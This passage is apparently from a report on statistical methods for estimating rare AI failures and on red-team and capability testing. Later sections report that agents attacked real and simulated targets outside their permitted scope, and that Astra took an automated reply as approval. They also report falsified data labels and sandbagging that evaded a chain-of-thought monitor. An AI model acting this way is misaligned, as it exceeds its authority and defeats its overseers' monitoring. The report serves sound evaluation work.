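Aggregate risk, the chance of at least one failure, grows sooner. By the same line, 10,000 inputs should include about 90 with elicitation probabilities between 1.1% and 6.6%, nine between 6.6% and 19%, and one above 19%. Even if each input is at the bottom of its range, the aggregate risk is 84%. Jones and colleagues likewise found that aggregate risk could be high when no single query had a high elicitation probability.

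The forecast is also sensitive to the measured scores. If the top score at 1,000 inputs had been −1.1, the forecast for 100,000 inputs would be 26%, and at −0.9 it would be 48%. The top score in a sample easily varies this much by chance.

### How accurate the forecasts were

Jones and colleagues tested the method mainly on requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. A version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet without the usual refusals wrote 100,000 queries for each substance. The researchers tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base models from which Anthropic had developed them. The two Claude models came out in 2024, and the results may not apply to current models, which have had different safety training.

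When Jones and colleagues used 900 queries to forecast the worst-query risk for 90,000, 86% of the misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all the sizes they tested, 72% were. The average error on a log scale was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. For the average to be that high, the remaining 28% of forecasts must have been off by a factor of more than 1,000 on average, even if all the others were off by a full factor of ten.

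These errors are less alarming than they sound, because most of the forecasts were for the probability of one exact sentence that contained dangerous information. That probability is usually tiny, and confusing one in a trillion with one in a billion would rarely affect a decision.

The forecasts tended to overestimate, which is safer than the reverse, but they still underestimated the worst query in 34% of cases. A simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores underestimated it in 72%.

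For behavior frequency, the forecasts were off by a factor of about six on average, while the simpler method was off by a factor of more than 1,000. Jones and colleagues also used multiple-choice questions to test for behavior such as power-seeking and resisting shutdown across 100,000 system prompts. The average error in the forecast probability was 5 percentage points, compared with 12 for the simpler method. The average forecast error rose to 14 points on questions where no prompt in the test had raised the probability above 50%, the cases where a developer most needs a forecast.

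Finding the probability of one exact sentence takes little compute because it can be calculated from the model's own word probabilities in a single pass. But the same information can appear in many other sentences, so Jones and colleagues also ran a smaller experiment with Claude 3.5 Haiku. They sampled at least 100 replies to each of 10,000 queries and counted those that contained a relevant keyword. Their forecasts of worst-query risk were off by an average factor of 1.5, compared with 3 when they assumed that the highest probability in the test would also be the highest in deployment. When the highest probability crossed 50% only in deployment, the method predicted this 75% of the time.

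However, repeated sampling removes much of the method's efficiency advantage. Sampling 100 replies to each of 1,000 inputs takes 100,000 replies, enough to try 100,000 different inputs once each. Sampling 100 replies per input also can't distinguish an elicitation probability of one in 10,000 from zero. Jones and colleagues suggest stopping early on inputs unlikely to reach the top ten. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) presents another way to estimate the probabilities of individual rare events and proposes using the estimates in these forecasts.

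Jones and colleagues extrapolated by at most a factor of 1,000 in their experiments, but a company that serves millions of people might need to extrapolate from 1,000 test inputs to a billion uses, a factor of a million. They also assume that test and deployment inputs come from the same distribution, though they acknowledge that attackers may adapt to a model and that users may find new purposes for it.

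### Later tests of the method

*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) is the main later test of the method. It used real user prompts from WildChat that WildChat's creators had marked as toxic. The elicitation probability was the chance that a model's reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast of the worst case was too low for all eleven open-weight models tested, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters. In one example, chosen to show a large error, a forecast from 250 prompts was about 60 times too low for a set of 2,050 prompts.

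This is a much worse record than underestimates in 34% of cases, although an offensive first word is a narrow and fairly mild kind of failure. Schwarzer and Niekum explain the errors by splitting them into parts:

- Chance affects which scores appear in the test. With the standard way of estimating how rare the top scores are, the fitted line tends to rise too fast, so on average this makes forecasts too high. This may explain why Jones and colleagues overestimated more often than they underestimated.
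- The true relationship may be curved. If high scores are more common than a straight line implies, the forecast is too low, and if they are less common, it is too high.
- The test may lack a rare kind of input that appears in deployment, which makes the forecast too low.

The hardest problem to detect is a kind of input that is missing from the test. Suppose one customer-service request in 10,000 is a particular kind of fraud attempt that B handles badly. A test of 1,000 requests would contain none of these 90% of the time, and the ten highest scores would then all come from ordinary requests. The line could fit those scores perfectly and still be far too low for the 100 or so fraud attempts in a month's traffic.

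The forecasts can err in either direction. In simulations with 5,000 test prompts and 50,000 deployment prompts from WildChat, Schwarzer and Niekum found that the forecast was too high on average for an automatic toxicity rating and too low for a measure of how improbable a reply was under a small model. The toxicity rating has a maximum, so real scores level off while the forecast line keeps rising. A company therefore can't correct the forecasts with a fixed safety margin. It should hold back part of its test inputs and check whether forecasts from a small subset match the rest, though this won't reveal a kind of input that is missing from both.

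Schwarzer and Niekum propose changing the model so that the forecast becomes accurate. They repeatedly split a set of inputs into a small test and a large simulated deployment, then train the model to reduce the forecast error. In a game where a small model has to keep a password secret, this reduced the squared error by a factor of about 60. On the toxic prompts, a version that changed the model less reduced it by a factor of 3.2. Training against a risk score can teach a model to lower the score without becoming safer, for example by leaking the password later in the reply. They checked for this in one version of the game by sampling 8,064 longer replies per model. The original model leaked the password in 388 replies and the trained model in none.

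Angell and colleagues reported a more favorable test of forecasting from elicitation probabilities. They had another model reword 309 harmful questions 25 times each, then used 30% of the 7,725 rewordings to accurately predict the worst-query risk in the other 70%. But the second set was only 2.3 times as large as the first, and a random split would put rewordings of the same question in both. This test was therefore much easier than forecasting for a deployment with new kinds of requests.

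### Oversampling risky inputs

If testers know roughly where failures occur, they can test those inputs more often and use importance weights to correct for the oversampling. Suppose 1% of requests ask to change a payment card, and B leaks records in one in 1,000 of these requests and one in a million of the others. The overall rate is about 1.1 in 100,000, so a random test of 100,000 requests would contain about one leak, which is too few for a useful estimate.

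If the company makes card changes half of the test, it should see about 50 leaks among 50,000 such requests. The estimated leak rate for card changes is 0.1%, and multiplying by their 1% share of real traffic gives a contribution of one leak per 100,000 requests. The standard error is about 14% of that estimate, compared with nearly 100% for the random test.

But the company has learned very little about the other 99% of requests. If none of the 50,000 ordinary requests causes a leak, the 95% upper bound on their failure rate is six in 100,000, which is six times the estimated contribution from card changes. A single leak among them would almost triple the overall estimate, because each ordinary request has a weight of 1.98 and each card change a weight of only 0.02. Oversampling measures a known danger well, but it leaves fewer test requests for finding unknown ones.

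Angell and colleagues oversample risky replies instead of risky inputs. They create an unsafe version of a model by adding a fixed set of numbers to its internal activity, which makes harmful replies more likely. They then sample from the unsafe version and weight each reply $y_i$ by how likely the original model was to write it:

$$\hat p=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\frac{P_{\text{original}}(y_i)}{P_{\text{unsafe}}(y_i)}\,h(y_i)$$

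Here $k$ is the number of replies, and $h(y_i)$ is 1 if a judge labels the reply harmful and 0 otherwise. A harmful reply that the unsafe version is 1,000 times as likely to produce as the original model counts as a thousandth of a failure. If the elicitation probability is one in 10,000, 500 replies from the original model have a 95% chance of containing no harmful one. The unsafe version produces enough harmful replies in 500 samples to estimate that probability.

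If the unsafe model differs too much from the original, a few replies with large weights dominate the estimate. Angell and colleagues therefore search for a model that is unsafe enough to produce the failures but otherwise close to the original. In some variants of the method, the unsafe model writes only the start of a reply and the original model finishes it.

Their estimates matched those from ordinary sampling but needed 10 to 20 times fewer replies. However, the comparison used 10,000 ordinary replies per question and left out questions for which none of those replies was harmful, so it can't confirm much smaller estimates, such as the five in a trillion they report for one question to Phi-4. The method also requires access to the model's internal workings, so an outside tester couldn't use it on a model available only through an API.

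The same study shows why one elicitation probability is a poor guide to a whole topic. Llama-3.1-8B's estimated probability of giving a harmful reply to one question about spreading xenophobic attitudes was about one in eight million, but it was 28% for the most dangerous of 25 ordinary rewordings. A tester should therefore spread the budget over many wordings of each request.

Testers who can't see inside a model can estimate the probability of a rare failure in stages. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) do this for extremely long or repetitive replies in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*. They generate random prompts and score the severity of each reply. They keep the prompts with the most severe replies, create variations that produce replies at least as severe, and repeat until some replies reach the target severity. If they keep a tenth of the prompts in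 each of two stages and 30% of the final replies reach the target, the estimated probability is $0.1\times0.1\times0.3=0.3\%$.

Eshra and colleagues produced extreme behavior and estimated its probability with as few as 200 evaluations. They tested ten open-weight models and, for long replies only, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. But the probabilities apply to artificial prompts they built from another model's vocabulary. They say the results are for comparing models under common conditions and don't estimate how often the behavior occurs in deployment. The approach also needs a graded measure of severity, since a score that was only 0 or 1 would provide no intermediate stages.

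Schwarzer and Niekum object that these methods work by causing many failures, which could be dangerous if the failures are severe. The objection is stronger for an agent connected to real accounts than for a model that only writes text in an isolated test.

### When the grader makes more errors than the system

Rare failures require so many runs that a language model usually has to grade them. Suppose the true failure rate is one in 10,000 and the grader has 90% *sensitivity*, meaning that it flags 90% of real failures. It also flags 0.1% of harmless replies by mistake. In a million replies, the results would be:

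| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real failures | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Harmless replies | 1,000 | 998,900 | 999,900 |
| All replies | 1,090 | 998,910 | 1,000,000 |

Only 90 of the 1,090 flags, about 8%, are correct. The measured failure rate is 0.109%, eleven times the true rate, even though the grader classifies 99.9% of replies correctly.

These errors also hide differences between systems. If a second system fails twice as often, at two in 10,000, the grader flags 0.118% of its replies, only 8% more than for the first system.

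If the tester knows the grader's sensitivity $s$ and false-alarm rate $f$, the true rate can be recovered from the share of replies flagged, $r$:

$$p=\frac{r-f}{s-f}$$

When failures are rare, this correction is very sensitive to errors in the false-alarm rate. If the tester uses a false-alarm rate of 0.10%, the corrected failure rate is twice its true value when the real false-alarm rate is 0.11%, and negative when it is 0.09%. Measuring a 0.1% false-alarm rate with a standard error of even 10% of its value takes about 100,000 replies already known to be harmless.

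Having people check every flag is usually better. In the example, reviewing 1,090 replies would remove the false alarms and leave the 90 real failures. A second automatic grader could reduce the work. If it had the same error rates and its mistakes were unrelated to the first grader's, the two graders would both flag 81 of the real failures and only about one harmless reply. In practice, two language models may well misgrade the same replies.

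Checking the replies that the grader flagged doesn't reveal the failures it missed. In the example, ten failures remain among nearly a million unflagged replies, so a reviewer would have to read about 100,000 of them to find one. The tester can instead mix in known failures and measure the share $s$ that the grader catches. With $n$ runs and no confirmed failure, the upper bound on the failure rate is then about $3/(ns)$. If the grader catches only half of all failures, 3,000 such runs support a bound of 0.2% instead of 0.1%.

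A very low flag rate limits the number of false alarms. When OpenAI's graders flagged extremist content in 0.8 of every 100,000 GPT-5.2 replies, they can't have raised more false alarms than that. But the low rate doesn't limit how many failures they missed, and Williams and colleagues acknowledge that their graders may be imperfect. OpenAI's limit of about one in 200,000 messages for deployment simulation therefore applies to what its graders report, which could differ from what the model did.

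Elicitation probabilities also depend on the grader. If a judge wrongly flags one harmless reply in 10,000, a question sampled 10,000 times has a 63% chance of at least one false alarm. Angell and colleagues' results suggest that such errors explain only part of the increase they found with repeated sampling. Their judge flagged only 17.9% of the questions for Olmo-3-7B. If false alarms are equally likely for every question, the judge's false-alarm rate on that model was at most about one in 50,000 replies. At that rate, false alarms alone would produce harmful labels on 18% of Llama-3.1-8B's questions, far below the 74% observed.

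Oversampling doesn't remove this problem, because the weights correct for how often each reply occurs and leave the judge's labels unchanged. Jones and colleagues avoided it in most of their experiments by calculating the probability of an exact sentence, which requires no judge, but this measured something much narrower than the harm they cared about.

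## Searching for the worst case

Instead of waiting for a rare failure to turn up in a sample, a tester can go looking for one. People use the phrase "worst case" for three different things, so the tester first has to decide which of these to look for:

- the group of ordinary users who get the worst service, such as customers who write in a particular language;
- the worst failure that somebody could cause on purpose, such as a fraudster who wants other people's refunds;
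- the most that a model can do at a dangerous task, such as breaking into computer networks.

These searches have little in common. When testers look for groups the system serves poorly, they assume honest users and report an average for each group. When they look for attacks, the effort needed to cause a failure matters far more than how common the input is, because the attacker chooses the input. When they test for dangerous capabilities, they try to help the model succeed.

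### Planning a search

Other people can interpret the result only if the tester records five things before starting. For a search for attacks on the customer-service agent, they might be:

- the allowed inputs and conditions: any conversation of up to 20 messages, with no access to the company's own systems;
- who or what searches: two outside specialists and an automated attacker;
- the effort allowed: 40 hours per specialist and 5,000 automated conversations;
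- the safeguards that are on: the refund cap and the fraud filter, as in the live service;
- what counts as a failure: the payment system issues a refund that the rules forbid.

The choice of searcher can decide a comparison between models. OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra on a fixed set of attack prompts that other models had written to defeat earlier GPT models. The earlier models did worse than Astra, as OpenAI expected, because the prompts targeted their weaknesses. To check that Astra had not just learned to resist familiar attacks, OpenAI took half the prompts from an attacker it had not used in training. Independent searchers would be a stronger check, but they are rare in published research. In Navaie's pilot study, none of the ten alignment papers cited an outside replication, audit or attack test of its main claim.

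The safeguards active during a test determine whether the result describes the model or the whole product. If 5% of attacks succeed against the model alone and a separate filter stops 98% of those, 0.1% of attacks succeed against the product. Both figures are useful, but a reader who confuses them will be wrong by a factor of 50.

A loose definition of success can spoil a capability test, as METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol showed. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has found that every model it checked for cheating tried to cheat.

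### Success against effort

A single success rate leaves out how hard the searcher tried. If each attack goal counts as a task, pass@k is the expected share of goals that an attacker reaches within $k$ attempts, and plotting it against $k$ gives an *effort curve*. In OpenAI's tests of malicious instructions hidden in material that an agent reads, Astra resisted 99.79% of attempts, up from 96.23%. If every attempt had the same independent 0.21% chance of success, an attacker would have a 19% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts and an 88% chance in 1,000.

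Attack attempts are not all equally likely to succeed, so testers need to measure how the success rate rises with the number of attempts. If attempts succeed 10% of the time on average, an attacker could reach anywhere from 10% to 79% of the goals within 15 attempts, depending on how much the goals differ in difficulty. Gray Swan, a company that tests models against attacks, estimated the chance of at least one success within 15 attempts at 8.5% for Astra and 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

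If the curve has flattened by the time the budget runs out, more searching of the same kind probably won't find much, but a different searcher might.

The tester should also record the searches that found nothing. For example, suppose six of ten searches, each limited to 20 hours, find a failure after 2, 4, 5, 9, 12 and 18 hours, and the other four find none. The six successful searches took 8.3 hours on average, but reporting that a failure takes about eight hours to find would be misleading because it leaves out the four that found none. Of all ten searches, 30% had found a failure by 5 hours, 50% by 12 hours and 60% by 20 hours. For the other four, the tester knows only that a failure would have taken more than 20 hours to find.

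### Finding the weakest group

A search for the worst-served group tends to make that group look worse than it is. Suppose a company tests 20 groups of customers with 50 cases each, and the true success rate is 90% in every group. The lowest of the 20 observed rates will average about 81.5%. Any one group has only a 2.5% chance of scoring 80% or lower, but there is a 39% chance that at least one of the 20 will. This bias is the winner's curse in reverse, and it grows if the company also searches combinations of attributes such as language, region and device, because that adds many more groups.

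The company can correct for this by retesting the lowest-scoring groups on new cases. With 200 new cases, a group that was only unlucky the first time, and has a true rate of 90%, would score below 85% only about 1% of the time. A group with a true rate of 80% would score below 85% about 96% of the time. The company should base its estimate on the new cases alone. It chose the group because it scored low on the first 50 cases, so including them would bring back some of the bias.

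It should also retest more than one group. If 19 groups have a true rate of 90% and one has a true rate of 80%, the weak group will have the lowest score outright in about 53% of tests and be among the lowest three in about 80%. At 200 cases per group, retesting three groups takes 600 cases, while retesting all 20 takes 4,000.

If the company can't get new cases, it needs a stricter standard. To keep the chance of a false alarm across all 20 groups below 5%, it should conclude that a group is below 90% only if that group scores 74% or lower.

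### Testing the limits of a dangerous capability

OpenAI describes its results on dangerous capabilities as a lower bound, because better prompts, further training, longer runs or a different scaffold might reveal more capability. AISI found that raising limits on computing power changed how difficult a task agents could solve and how fast the best models seemed to be improving.

Safety training can also lower a model's score. OpenAI asked Astra 60 questions about the practical know-how needed to make biological weapons. Astra scored 63.3%, below the 80% expert baseline that OpenAI uses as a warning level, but it declined to answer many of the questions fully. When OpenAI counted all of those replies as correct, the score rose to 90.0%. This is a cautious upper bound for the answers Astra gave in this test, but a better scaffold might also have corrected some of its wrong answers.

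Zero Energy, AISI's hardest test of hacking ability, is a simulated company network with strong defenses and no planted way in. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI had predicted no model released in 2026 would solve it. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, while GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs that it completed, and an infrastructure problem ended a twelfth.

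Twelve successes in 12 runs put GPT-6.2 Astra's success rate on this network above 78%, with 95% confidence. But all 12 runs were on the same network, so they are much weaker evidence about any other. The test conditions limit the claim further. AISI had disabled the models' safeguards, no security team was watching the network, and a setup error let the models reach internal systems they should first have had to break into, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports a warning from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre that the results don't prove AI can reliably break into any well-defended organization.

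The median successful run cost \$168 for GPT-6.2 Astra and \$429 for GPT-6 Astra, so money would not be much of a barrier for an attacker with access to an unprotected model. Sol's failures are harder to interpret because, as AISI noted, a better scaffold, a bigger budget or a human guide could improve results.

### AISI's tests of GPT-6 Astra

AISI also tested whether Astra would attack targets nobody had told it to attack. The test followed an incident in July 2026, when AISI gave agents live internet access during cyber evaluations and some of them took action against real people and organizations. AISI found 19 actions outside the permitted scope in 10 of 122 runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and Sol took the other two in a single run. The agents had permission to attack only a simulated network. But according to OpenAI, AISI had not explicitly told them how they could use the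 internet, and AISI considers this a possible contributing cause.

AISI then simulated similar conditions. The agent gets a hard cybersecurity task, earlier attempts have failed, and internet access seems to be on by accident. Other language models simulate every tool's responses, so the agent can't reach any real system. AISI counted *supply-chain attacks*, in which an attacker slips malicious code into software that other people rely on. It tested Astra before release, without the classifiers that normally block such activity.

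AISI published its findings on September 28. In its one-line summary, AISI says that Astra carried out this kind of attack more often than previous OpenAI models. The percentages appear in Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). Astra's system card, first published on September 3, gives different counts.

| Published by | Conditions | Result |
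|---|---|---|
| Help Net Security | Simulation | Completed attacks in 29.2% of runs for Astra, 6.3% for Sol and none for GPT-5.5 |
| OpenAI | Simulation, instructions silent about internet access | Astra: 60 of 499 runs (12.0%) |
| OpenAI | Simulation, instructions more explicitly rule out the internet | Astra: 2 of 500 runs (0.4%) |
| AISI | July incident, live internet | Sol: any out-of-scope action in 1 of 35 runs (2.9%) |

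The July figure measures something else, since it includes any action outside the scope and comes from different tasks. The 29.2% and 12.0% figures are harder to reconcile. They can't both be simple shares of the same 499 runs, because no whole number of attacks out of 499 gives 29.2%. AISI may have changed the scenarios, the model version or the definition of an attack between the two reports, but neither OpenAI nor Help Net Security explains the difference. Averaging the two figures, or quoting either one as Astra's attack rate, would be a mistake.

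The comparison between models is more reliable. If AISI ran Astra and Sol equally often, it must have run each at least 48 times to get both percentages. At 48 runs each, Astra would have attacked 14 times and Sol three times. Even with so few runs, a gap this large would occur by chance less than 1% of the time, assuming the runs were independent.

The instructions made a bigger difference than the choice between Astra and Sol. Ruling out the internet more explicitly cut Astra's attack rate by a factor of 30, to 0.4%. That rate still matters to anyone who runs many such tests, because a batch of 122 runs would have a 39% chance of at least one attack.

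The simulated user's replies may also have affected the rate. Astra often asked for permission before attacking and received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgment. Astra sometimes treated this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. A human supervisor who answered "no" might have prevented some of these attacks.

Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, found the July attacks on real targets entirely unsurprising because AISI had given the agents internet access and disabled the classifiers. These conditions do make attacks easier, but they alone don't explain Astra's behavior, because GPT-5.5 was also in the September test and never completed an attack.

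AISI considers simulation awareness the main limitation. Astra often considered whether its environment was simulated, and sometimes correctly identified mistakes in the simulation. If it attacked only when it correctly concluded that nothing was real, the result would be much weaker evidence about real systems. However, models from other developers have acted outside their scope after wrongly stating that parts of a real environment were simulated. In early September, AISI was still running experiments to find out how much the belief that it is in a simulation influences Astra.

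The results support three claims about Astra without its cyber classifiers:

- it sometimes carries out complete supply-chain attacks on simulated targets that nobody asked it to attack;
- it did so more often than Sol and GPT-5.5 in AISI's test;
- more explicit instructions greatly reduce this behavior but don't eliminate it.

These results don't show how often Astra would do this in ordinary use, where people set different tasks and OpenAI's safeguards are on. AISI was also testing for a kind of failure it already knew about. It says that finding failures no earlier model has shown is an open technical problem.

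### When a model may hide its behavior or ability

Finding nothing is less reassuring if the model may have recognized the test. In the earlier example of a search that catches 80% of unsafe systems, a clean result multiplied the odds of safety by five. If half of the systems the search would have caught recognized the test and behaved well, a clean result would multiply the odds by only about 1.7.

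Astra's system card reports a clean result of this kind. OpenAI gave the model extremely hard hacking tasks and planted easier, out-of-bounds targets nearby. At the highest reasoning effort, Sol mounted a substantial attack on these targets in 55.4% of runs, and Astra never did. OpenAI warns that this does not establish that Astra would respect every boundary in real settings, because the test used only two planted services, in unusually difficult tasks. AISI's results justify the warning, because Astra attacked other out-of-scope targets in at least 12% of runs when its instructions didn't mention the internet.

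In a simulated research task run by Apollo Research, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for Sol. But Apollo had only three days for testing, and Astra often mentioned that it was being evaluated, so Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehavior were not substantial evidence about whether Astra is aligned. AISI found no cases of Astra sabotaging AI safety research, but cautioned that it had tested a narrow range of behaviors and that models may act differently outside a simulation.

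Capability tests have a related problem called *sandbagging*, in which a model deliberately underperforms. To test whether it could detect sandbagging, OpenAI told models to do it. On a multiple-choice test of dangerous knowledge, both Astra and Sol lowered their accuracy from 84.8% to 68.9%. OpenAI then told them to hide what they were doing from a monitor that read their chain of thought. The monitor caught nearly all of Sol's deliberate errors but fewer than 11% of Astra's. On a coding test, it caught none of Astra's deliberate errors.

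OpenAI concludes that it probably could not reliably catch Astra if the model tried to sandbag covertly. The experiment shows that Astra can hide underperformance when instructed to, but not that it does so on its own initiative.

Sandbagging can make a score too low but never too high, so it gives no reason to doubt Astra's successes on Zero Energy. It matters more for OpenAI's judgment that Astra has not reached the company's Critical level for biological and chemical weapons, because that judgment relies on Astra scoring below the threshold on all four current tests.
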